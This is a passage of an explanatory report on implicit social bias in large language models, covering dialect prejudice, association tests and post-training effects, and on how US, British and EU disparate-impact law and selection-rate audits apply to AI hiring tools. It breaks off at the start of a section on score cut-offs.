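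A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still apply it in a task. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when asked to describe a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decide which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management, it tended to give management to Ben. The first prompt looks like something raters would have seen in post-training. The second looks like routine planning, so associations from pretraining can affect the answer more. The two responses seem inconsistent only if we assume that both come from a single stored opinion about women.

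### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for racial stereotypes without mentioning race. They adapted the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists use to study how listeners judge speakers of two languages or dialects from recordings. They gave each model a tweet in African American English or standard American English ("I be so happy when I wake up" or "I am so happy when I wake up") and had it complete a sentence about what the writer tends to be like. They then compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". One set of texts contained 2,019 tweets with translations, so that only the dialect differed, and another contained 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4).

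The team compared the models' adjectives with those Americans have chosen for ethnic groups in psychologists' surveys since 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", all among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' adjectives for the dialect were less favourable than those in any of the human surveys. The adjectives were much more positive when the prompt named African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every leading adjective was positive when the prompt named the group and negative when it showed only the dialect.

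African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, although a job's link with the dialect explained only about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. In a mock trial where the only evidence was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the African American English group and 22.8 per cent of the standard English group.

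Courts don't sentence people based on tweets, so these rates are useful only for comparing dialects, but the difference between dialects is well supported. The team repeated the test with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could explain the results. Each of the eight grammatical features they examined, such as "finna" for the near future, produced the stereotype to some degree. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more of the prejudice.

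### Association tests on models that pass explicit ones

Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 tests that it passed. On one benchmark of questions that could not be answered from the information given, it said so 98 per cent of the time. They then gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. In one run it wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven scientific ones. They scored runs by adding the two shares and subtracting 1, so this run scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In a run on race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scored 1.

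Tests of eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health found bias on 19 of them. The exceptions were stereotypes about names of Asian and Hispanic origin. On sexual orientation, the models favoured gay people. Larger models tended to show more bias, as they did with dialect.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the test on later models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* tested seven, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, but most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in both languages.

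Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's implicit social bias changes when it writes out intermediate steps before answering, as many newer models do by default. They used 15 of the stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, with 50 runs for each.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
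|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Without reasoning, all four families still paired groups with stereotyped words. Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude but made no significant difference for Gemini and Llama. The researchers turned reasoning on with a setting for Claude and Gemini and with a prompt for Llama. The GPT row compares two separate models, which may differ in other ways. All these models came out in 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

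Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but usually appears near words for bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" usually appears near words for good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it evidently doesn't weaken everything a model has learned from neighbouring words. The drop for GPT and Claude may depend on how their developers trained them to handle social groups.

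### Does post-training remove, hide or overcorrect stereotypes?

If post-training removes associations, it should reduce bias on every kind of test. Some evidence fits this prediction. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the models that had only been pretrained favoured the "we" group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models showed this pattern.

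Indirect tests give a different result. Hofmann and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3, trained without human feedback, and its successor GPT-3.5, trained with it. They rated the adjectives the models associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt showed only African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could easily produce. They concluded that human feedback hides racism. Their abstract says that such training widens the gap between open and covert stereotypes. The gap did widen in this comparison, because the open stereotypes became more favourable.

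The two GPT models may differ in more than human feedback. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a better-controlled comparison, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differ only in post-training. The study used 9,232 prompts about Black and white people. Some asked how much the model agreed with a stereotype, and others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent, but raised them from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent in the pairing task, where an unbiased model would score 50.

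To find out why, the team copied the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B at the word "black" or "white" in a pairing prompt. They inserted it into another prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour, and measured how much the probability of each answer rose. With activity from the post-trained model, the probability of "colour" rose by 0.188 more than that of "race". With activity from the model before post-training, the difference was close to zero and slightly favoured "race". The team proposes that the cautious behaviour learned in post-training starts only when the model represents the topic as race, and that an ambiguous word list does not trigger it. When they edited the internal activity to mark the words as racial, biased pairings became less common, which supports a causal link.

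This is the best internal evidence that post-training can leave a stereotype in place. The results for Claude also support this. Apsel and Jones raised its score from 0.181 to 0.589 by turning reasoning off, without retraining it, so the association must still have been in the model.

The same experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that some tests of racial bias may partly measure associations with colour. If a model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "agony" because of what people write about darkness and mourning. GPT-4's maximum score of 1 on race may partly reflect such writing. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which leave little doubt about race, the post-trained model gave biased answers only 38.5 per cent of the time. Tests that use dialect or men's and women's names avoid the ambiguity of "black", so it does not account for their results.

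A score of 38.5 is below the neutral 50, so the model gave the negative word to the white name more often. This supports the view that post-training overcorrects. The uniformly positive adjectives that GPT-4 gave for African Americans also fit that view. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) suggests overcompensation as one reason why models rated women more hireable than men with the same résumé. The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Activity from prompts with names pushed the 8B model strongly towards "race", so it represents race when names reveal it. But that measurement comes from the 8B model and the 38.5 per cent from the 70B one, and it does not show what pushes the answers past neutral.

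Differences in the prompts explain some of the conflict between these findings. Post-trained models avoid stereotypes, or lean the other way, when a prompt makes the group obvious, but they tend to fall back on associations from pretraining when it doesn't. Removing every association learned from text might still not prevent bias. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can also develop new social biases through their own exploration, a risk like that of the patrol system that learned from its own visits.

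### Do association tests predict decisions?

The words a model associates with the name "Julia" matter little to an employer unless the association affects whom the model recommends. Psychologists have argued for years over whether the Implicit Association Test predicts people's behaviour, and earlier research on language models found little correlation between associations in embeddings and behaviour in tasks.

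Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word association task and then make a related decision, such as who should lead which workshop. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. If the chance of a stereotyped decision were 50 per cent at a score of 0, it would be 73 per cent at a score of 1. Scores from OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well.

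Their design favours a positive result. They acknowledge that the decision prompts closely mirrored the word lists, and GPT-4 made each decision with its own word pairings already in the conversation, which could have influenced its choice. Overall, decisions were less biased than associations. The models refused about 20 per cent of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

The bias shrank further when each question to GPT-4 was about only one person. When the question was whether a female student should study science, 91 per cent of its answers were yes, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. The form of the question could matter in hiring, since an employer may ask a model to score each applicant separately or to choose between two.

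Hofmann and colleagues also measured associations and decisions in the same models, and the two mostly agreed, except that the "base" version of T5 did not follow the pattern in death sentences. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found embedding effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for gender. In their simulated recruitment with six models, women received lower recommendation scores when a job advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and wording about cooperation partly reversed the penalty. Finding both kinds of bias together is weaker evidence than showing that models with stronger associations make more unequal decisions.

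A model may also be used for several decisions, and its bias can differ between them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched résumés. The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions but were only slightly more likely to recommend them for managerial jobs. Developers can use an association test to choose which decisions to check, but not to predict how large a gap in selection rates will be.

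### What researchers mean by bias

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers' motivations were often vague. They asked researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. According to Keita and colleagues, a 2021 study by Blodgett's group found unstated assumptions in four widely used benchmarks.

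The criticism applies to much of the evidence here. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, including the pleasantness of flowers, and reserve "stereotyped" for associations that lead to harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a stereotyped association. Hofmann and colleagues separate representational harm, such as a demeaning picture of a dialect's speakers, from allocational harm, such as worse jobs. A model could cause either without the other. Combining them in one score would hide who was harmed and how.

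It is also unclear whether a bias score of zero is always desirable. Most people would want no association between "black" and "agony". But an embedding that scored zero on occupations would have lost accurate information about who does which job, which an employer studying its own workforce might need. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no measured bias either, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

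## The legal test for discrimination without intent

Employment law applies to decisions, so a stereotype inside a model has no legal consequence until an employer uses the model to choose people. Someone rejected this way will rarely have evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. American, British and EU courts all allow claims of disparate impact or indirect discrimination without such evidence, but they differ on how strong the employer's justification must be and who has to prove what.

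### Griggs v. Duke Power

The American doctrine comes from a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power had 95 employees there, 14 of them Black, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965 the company employed Black people only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Existing employees needed a diploma to transfer or, from that September, passing scores on two tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so they would have excluded about half of all graduates.

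Duke Power applied the same requirements to everyone, but their effects were unequal. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. In another case, an employer used a set of tests that included Duke Power's two, and 58 per cent of white people passed, compared with 6 per cent of Black people. Neither comparison was based on Duke Power's applicants, but the appeal court had already agreed that white people did far better on the company's requirements.

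The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but ruled unanimously for the employees. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer must show that such a practice is related to job performance. Duke Power had not studied whether its requirements met this standard. A vice-president testified that the company thought they would generally improve its workforce. White employees without diplomas, hired under the old rules, were doing their jobs well and being promoted at about the same rate as graduates.

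The Court anticipated the argument about models trained on past data when it said that employers could not keep neutral tests that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. The Black employees had gone to inferior segregated schools, so a diploma was partly a proxy for race. The Court required tests to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", but it did not object to testing itself or ask employers to prefer less qualified people.

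### The three steps since 1991

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries in Alaska, the Court made the employer's defence easier. The employer now had only to produce evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court justified this by pointing to cases of intentional discrimination, in which the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff. Congress disagreed, and in 1991 it put the burden of persuasion back on the employer and wrote the test into Title VII. The provision now stands in the U.S. Code, under *The Public Health and Welfare*, and a claim goes through three steps:

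1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) summarises the step in much these words.

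The requirement to identify a particular practice could be an obstacle for someone rejected by a model with thousands of features. But the plaintiff may challenge the decision process as a whole if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". An employer therefore gains little at the first step from using a model whose parts can't be analyzed separately.

Congress left "business necessity" undefined. It also gave "alternative employment practice" the meaning it had on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. Earlier cases do not settle how much extra cost an employer must accept, so courts can disagree about a screening model that reduces the disparity but is slightly less accurate or more expensive.

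In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidance on how disparate impact applies to selection algorithms. The guidance covered only the first step of the legal test. It expressly excluded whether a tool validly measures job-related traits, the question most likely to decide a case about a predictive model.

Age claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the 1991 amendments to Title VII do not apply to them. An employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than the necessity that Title VII requires, and the employee cannot win merely by pointing to a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held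 that only employees, not job applicants, can bring these claims. If a résumé screener rejects older applicants and women at the same rate, the older applicants may therefore have a weaker case.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

Under section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, a claimant must identify a provision, criterion or practice that the employer applies, or would apply, to everyone. This could be a single feature in a model, a cut-off score or a whole ranking system. It must put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the claimant must suffer that disadvantage. The employer then loses unless it can show that the measure is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU equality directives contain a very similar test, which requires the means to be appropriate and necessary.

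Neither text sets a minimum size for the disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, two women challenged a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985 about 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. American regulators generally treat ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign. The European Court of Justice doubted in 1999 that the gap was large enough by itself, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted in 2000 that this gap qualified. The women still lost because the Lords found the rule adequately justified, as the government could reasonably believe that it encouraged employers to hire. On this reasoning, a modest gap that a screener produces year after year could be enough to require a justification.

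A worker may be unable to find out how a system reached its result. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Danfoss* (1989), long before employers used machine learning. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements based on factors such as flexibility, training and seniority. Women in the grades at issue earned less on average than men, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated the supplements. The Court ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque, and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

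The Court also said that if Danfoss used "flexibility" to reward the quality of people's work and this systematically favoured men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A court that took the same view of supervisors' ratings would be sceptical of a model trained on them, even if the model predicted the ratings well. *Danfoss* was about pay, though, and a rejected applicant usually has less information than an employee. In *Meister* (2012) the Court held that an applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything may count as evidence against it.

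The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not have to explain why a test disadvantages their group. The Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before they could seek promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at less than half the rate of white candidates, and older candidates did much worse than younger ones, but nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal agreed with the Home Office that the claimants had to explain the difference. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Claimants must show that the test puts their group at a disadvantage, which statistics can often establish, and that they suffered the disadvantage themselves. An employer can still argue that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing, or that the test is justified.

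*Essop* suits claims about opaque models because a rejected applicant only needs to compare pass rates. But the comparison is possible only if someone has those rates, and British employers do not have to publish them.

In December 2020 a court in Bologna applied the EU test to software that ranked workers. The food delivery company Deliveroo let riders with better records book their shifts before others. Riders who missed a booked shift or cancelled it too late could lose points whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. Unions brought the case, and the court found indirect discrimination. Under Italian law, the protected ground of personal belief covered trade union activity, so treating strikers like riders who had just not turned up could put them at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo had not shown that its system was justified. The court based its finding on how the rule operated,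 without statistics comparing groups of riders. As far as the ruling shows, the ranking did not come from a model trained on past decisions, so the case offers little guidance on such models. It does confirm that a company cannot avoid the law by having software apply a rule to everyone regardless of their reasons.

### One résumé screener under both tests

Suppose an employer gets 500 applications from men and 500 from women and will interview 340 people. It uses a model trained to predict which employees will get high ratings from their supervisors. The model selects 200 men (40 per cent) and 140 women (28 per cent), so the impact ratio is 0.70. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times.

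The model gives lower scores to people with employment gaps, and more women than men have taken time off to care for children. Among people the employer has hired, the scores have a correlation of 0.25 with supervisors' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A version that ignores employment gaps would select 165 women and 175 men, a ratio of 0.94, and its scores would have a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings.

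A rejected woman in the United States would begin with the selection rates. She could challenge the penalty for gaps, or the whole model if nobody could separate its parts. The employer would cite the correlation of 0.25 in its defense, and a court might well accept it. She would then have to show that the version that ignores gaps serves the employer's needs. If the court expects an alternative to perform exactly as well, she loses because the correlation drops from 0.25 to 0.23. If the alternative only has to serve the employer's legitimate needs, she has a good case, provided that the employer refuses to switch.

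In Britain her opening evidence would be much the same, and under *Essop* she would not need to know about the employment gaps. The main difference is in the employer's defence. Choosing people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim, but the employer must also show that this model is a proportionate way to pursue it. A tribunal would weigh the model's usefulness against its effect on women and ask why the employer could not use the version with almost no disparity, and a gain of 0.02 in correlation is a weak justification. If the employer switched to that version after she complained, the switch would not excuse her earlier rejection.

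| Stage | United States (Title VII) | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant challenges | A particular practice, or the whole process if nobody can separate its parts | A provision, criterion or practice |
| What the employer must show | The model is job related and consistent with business necessity | The model is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
| Who must deal with alternatives | The applicant, who must show one that the employer refuses to adopt | The employer, who must show that a less harmful method would not do |
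| Likely result for this model | Uncertain, depending on how equal an alternative must be | The employer probably loses |

If no version of the model had a smaller disparity, the American claim would fail once the employer had shown business necessity. The British claim could still succeed, because a tribunal may decide that a weak predictor does not justify excluding so many women.

### Can a model justify itself by predicting?

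The employer in this example relies on its model's ability to predict ratings. Barocas and Selbst argued that employers could defend almost any competently built model this way. Someone harmed by a model that nobody designed to discriminate will usually have to claim disparate impact. The employer can answer that the model predicts a legitimate job outcome, which case law and federal guidelines accept as a justification. Data mining searches for whatever predicts the outcome, so the same process produces both the disparity and the evidence used to justify it. This is true even if the correlations come from past prejudice, discrimination by others or flawed data. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of such models unless there is a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious.

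The strength of the argument depends on what the model is trained to predict. The federal guidelines on employee selection, adopted in 1978, let an employer validate a test with data showing that it predicts important elements of work behaviour. Past hiring decisions reflect managers' approval, which is not work behaviour, so an employer that trains a model on them should not be able to defend it by showing that it predicts them accurately. An employer has a better defence if it trains the model on sales or length of service.

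In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used. The decision is a precedent for questioning a biased or vague label in a model's training data. To use it, a plaintiff must know what the model predicts and how the employer measured that outcome, but vendors rarely publish either.

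The hardest case for the law is a model that accurately predicts a sound measure of performance but selects fewer people from one group because of unequal schooling or some other earlier disadvantage. Barocas and Selbst linked this case to a disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. The model is unobjectionable if the purpose is to stop employers classifying people by race or sex, but if the purpose is to prevent the continued subordination of some groups, the model may contribute to it.

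Kim agrees that courts will miss the sources of data-driven bias if they apply existing doctrine mechanically, but she thinks Title VII already contains a better basis for such claims. Under the statute, an employer may not "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another listed characteristic. Kim reads this as a direct ban on what she calls "classification bias", the use of classification schemes that worsen inequality based on these characteristics. On this reading, an employer whose model has a biased effect would have to do more than report a correlation. The employer, which has the records, would bear the burden of showing that no problem with the data or the construction of the model was biasing the results.

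The statute's wording weakens Kim's reading. Congress provided in 1991 that a plaintiff establishes disparate impact "only if" the claim meets the statutory steps, so a court may doubt that it can add a separate test for algorithms. Kim's approach is easier to defend as a way to decide what counts as "job related," a term Congress did not define.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, another reply to Barocas and Selbst, is written as a fictional judgment from the supreme court of Zootopia. It concerns a model that predicts a legitimate goal but has a disparate impact, and it is slightly more optimistic about what existing law can do. The court requires the employer to show that the model's scores both correlate with job performance and explain it. In the résumé example, the employer would have to explain how an employment gap relates to someone's ability to do the job. An employer who answers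 that skills go out of date can test that claim, but one who has no answer loses the case. This rule would discourage employers from using models they cannot interpret, including some that predict well for good reasons.

### When the bias is direct discrimination

Both replies accept that algorithmic bias is mainly a matter of disparate impact. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth challenged that assumption for British and EU law in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argued that some biased outputs are direct discrimination. The label has large consequences, because an employer generally can't justify direct discrimination, however accurate its model. (Age is the main exception.)

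Direct discrimination in Britain does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because pension age depended wholly on sex. Courts similarly treat rejecting someone for being pregnant as direct discrimination against women, even though not all women are pregnant.

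Amazon's tool is a plausible example. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and that penalty, like one for pregnancy, falls only on women. The argument could also apply to a model that combined several harmless-looking features into what amounted to a hidden record of sex. It would not cover the penalty for employment gaps, because many men have gaps too, or the club in the earlier worked example, because a fifth of the disadvantaged group belonged to it. Those would remain cases of indirect discrimination.

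How closely a proxy must match a group therefore matters, but is hard to determine for a trained model. Suppose a combination of features identifies women correctly 99 per cent of the time. The cases on pension age and pregnancy involve criteria with a fixed legal or biological link to sex, so they do not settle whether a very strong statistical link is enough for direct discrimination. A claimant would also need access to the model to prove which features it used, whereas a claim of indirect discrimination under *Essop* needs only the model's results.

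### Quotas and the Constitution

Critics of disparate impact law say it pushes employers towards quotas. If unequal selection rates can lead to a lawsuit, an employer may protect itself by choosing people by race or sex until the rates are equal. The Supreme Court shared this worry in *Wards Cove*, where it refused to let workers rely only on the high share of non-white people in cannery jobs and their low share in other jobs, because employers might then see quotas as their only practical option.

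*Ricci* is the critics' main example. New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters, and white candidates did better than others. Facing a possible disparate impact suit, the city discarded the results. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

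In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact can be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Any alternative practice the plaintiff proposes must be equally effective, taking cost into account, and the employer's judgment prevails if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

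The opinion treats aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job related, although Duke Power failed to justify the same kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The department's lawyers explain *Griggs* by citing signs of intent in that case, such as the fact that Duke Power introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court let stand the finding that there was no discriminatory purpose, and held that good intentions do not make a requirement lawful if it is unrelated to the job. If courts adopted the department's reading, Title VII would rarely apply to a model whose disparity nobody intended, and the résumé screener would easily pass.

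Defenders of the existing law reply that it does not penalise disparities alone. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, stresses in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) that employers are liable only for practices they cannot justify. An employer can respond to a disparity by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, which also helps people outside the protected group. The centre's example is credit checks, which exclude anyone who has fallen behind on a student loan.

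Title VII also contains provisions against quotas. It does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and it bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer that adopted a quota would exchange one legal risk for another, as New Haven did. The Office of Legal Counsel counters that the pressure to act on race is real, because New Haven did so even though it would probably have won a disparate impact suit. New Haven's decision is good evidence that employers can give in to this pressure, but it does not show how often they do.

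An employer with a screening model needs to know whether it may compare selection rates by race and then choose a different model. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This view is hard to reconcile with the third step of the 1991 test, which makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative with a smaller disparity. An employer can hardly consider such an alternative without looking at the disparity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their applicant screening for disparate impact.

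The opinion does not bind the courts. It neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims or claims under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. In a 2015 decision that both sides cite, the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing. The Court warned that liability based solely on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions, and it relied on safeguards such as proof of causation and a chance for defendants to justify their policies. Defenders of disparate impact liability can say that the 1991 test already includes both.

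In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents claim that the district designed a race-neutral policy to disadvantage Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the case because these children were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case differs from those of people rejected by résumé screeners, which usually involve a disparity that nobody intended. Even so, Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

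## Outcome audits: comparing selection rates between groups

A claim of disparate impact usually starts with selection rates, and an employer checking its own hiring must start there too. An outcome audit compares the rates at which real applicants from different groups passed a stage of hiring. The auditor picks the stage, lists everyone who reached it and identifies each person's group. The auditor then calculates selection rates and impact ratios, tests whether chance could explain the gaps, and looks for a cause. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor's choices can change the result.

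### Choosing the pool and the stage

The right pool for comparing selection rates is usually everyone who applied for the same job over the same period. Suppose a firm uses one tool to fill two jobs. For an engineering job, 400 men and 100 women apply, and the tool passes half of each group. For a marketing job, 100 men and 400 women apply, and it passes a tenth of each. Men and women pass at the same rate within each job, but the combined figures show 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women passing, a ratio of 0.43. Combining jobs can also hide a real gap if the tool favours men for one job and women for the other. Even a well-chosen pool leaves out people who never saw the employer's advertising or were put off by it.

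Small gaps compound over several stages. If a résumé screen, a test and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.90 for women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73. A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies usually take no action over a single stage if the whole process shows no disparity.

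In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a written test that Connecticut state employees had to pass to compete for a promotion. Black candidates failed more often than white candidates, but the state promoted so many of the Black candidates who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The Court held that this final result did not excuse the test. An employer therefore needs selection rates for each stage, including any stage that software handles.

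### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for an impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government now plans to rescind. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above that threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

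Agencies use the rule to decide which employers to look at, but it does not define discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may be able to justify its method, and one with 0.90 may still lose a case. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

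### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Two made-up employers show why an auditor needs a significance test as well as a ratio.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) |
| Women selected | 44 of 200 (22%) | 5,400 of 20,000 (27%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| z | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Below four-fifths? | Yes | No |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |

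The z in the table is the gap between the two selection rates divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the two groups had the same prospects:

z = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/number of men + 1/number of women))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined. At the small employer p is 104 ÷ 400, or 0.26, and the standard error is 0.044. The gap of 0.08 is 1.8 times the standard error, so z is 1.8. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7 per cent of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. The Supreme Court suggested a similar threshold in 1977, saying that a difference of more than two or three standard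 deviations makes chance a suspect explanation. At the large employer z is 6.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The two tests disagree because the ratio does not depend on the number of applicants, while z grows with it. With the same selection rates but 231 applicants of each sex instead of 200, the small employer's gap would have been statistically significant.

The ratio measures how large the gap is, and the significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. Relying on either alone leads to mistakes. If the small employer's tool treated men and women identically, the ratio would still fall below four-fifths by chance in about one audit in five. But if the tool's long-run selection rates were 30 and 22 per cent, a significance test on 400 people would miss the disparity more than half the time. A non-significant result in a small audit therefore does not mean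 that the tool is fair. At the large employer, 600 more women would have passed at the men's rate, even though the ratio was 0.90.

Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* reports that U.S. federal appeals courts are split on whether small impacts are legally insignificant at the first step of a claim. The disagreement matters more as employers screen more people by software, because a gap of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant when a vendor has millions of applicants.

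### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools produce a score and the employer chooses the cut-off, and that choice changes the impact ratio. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, and B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

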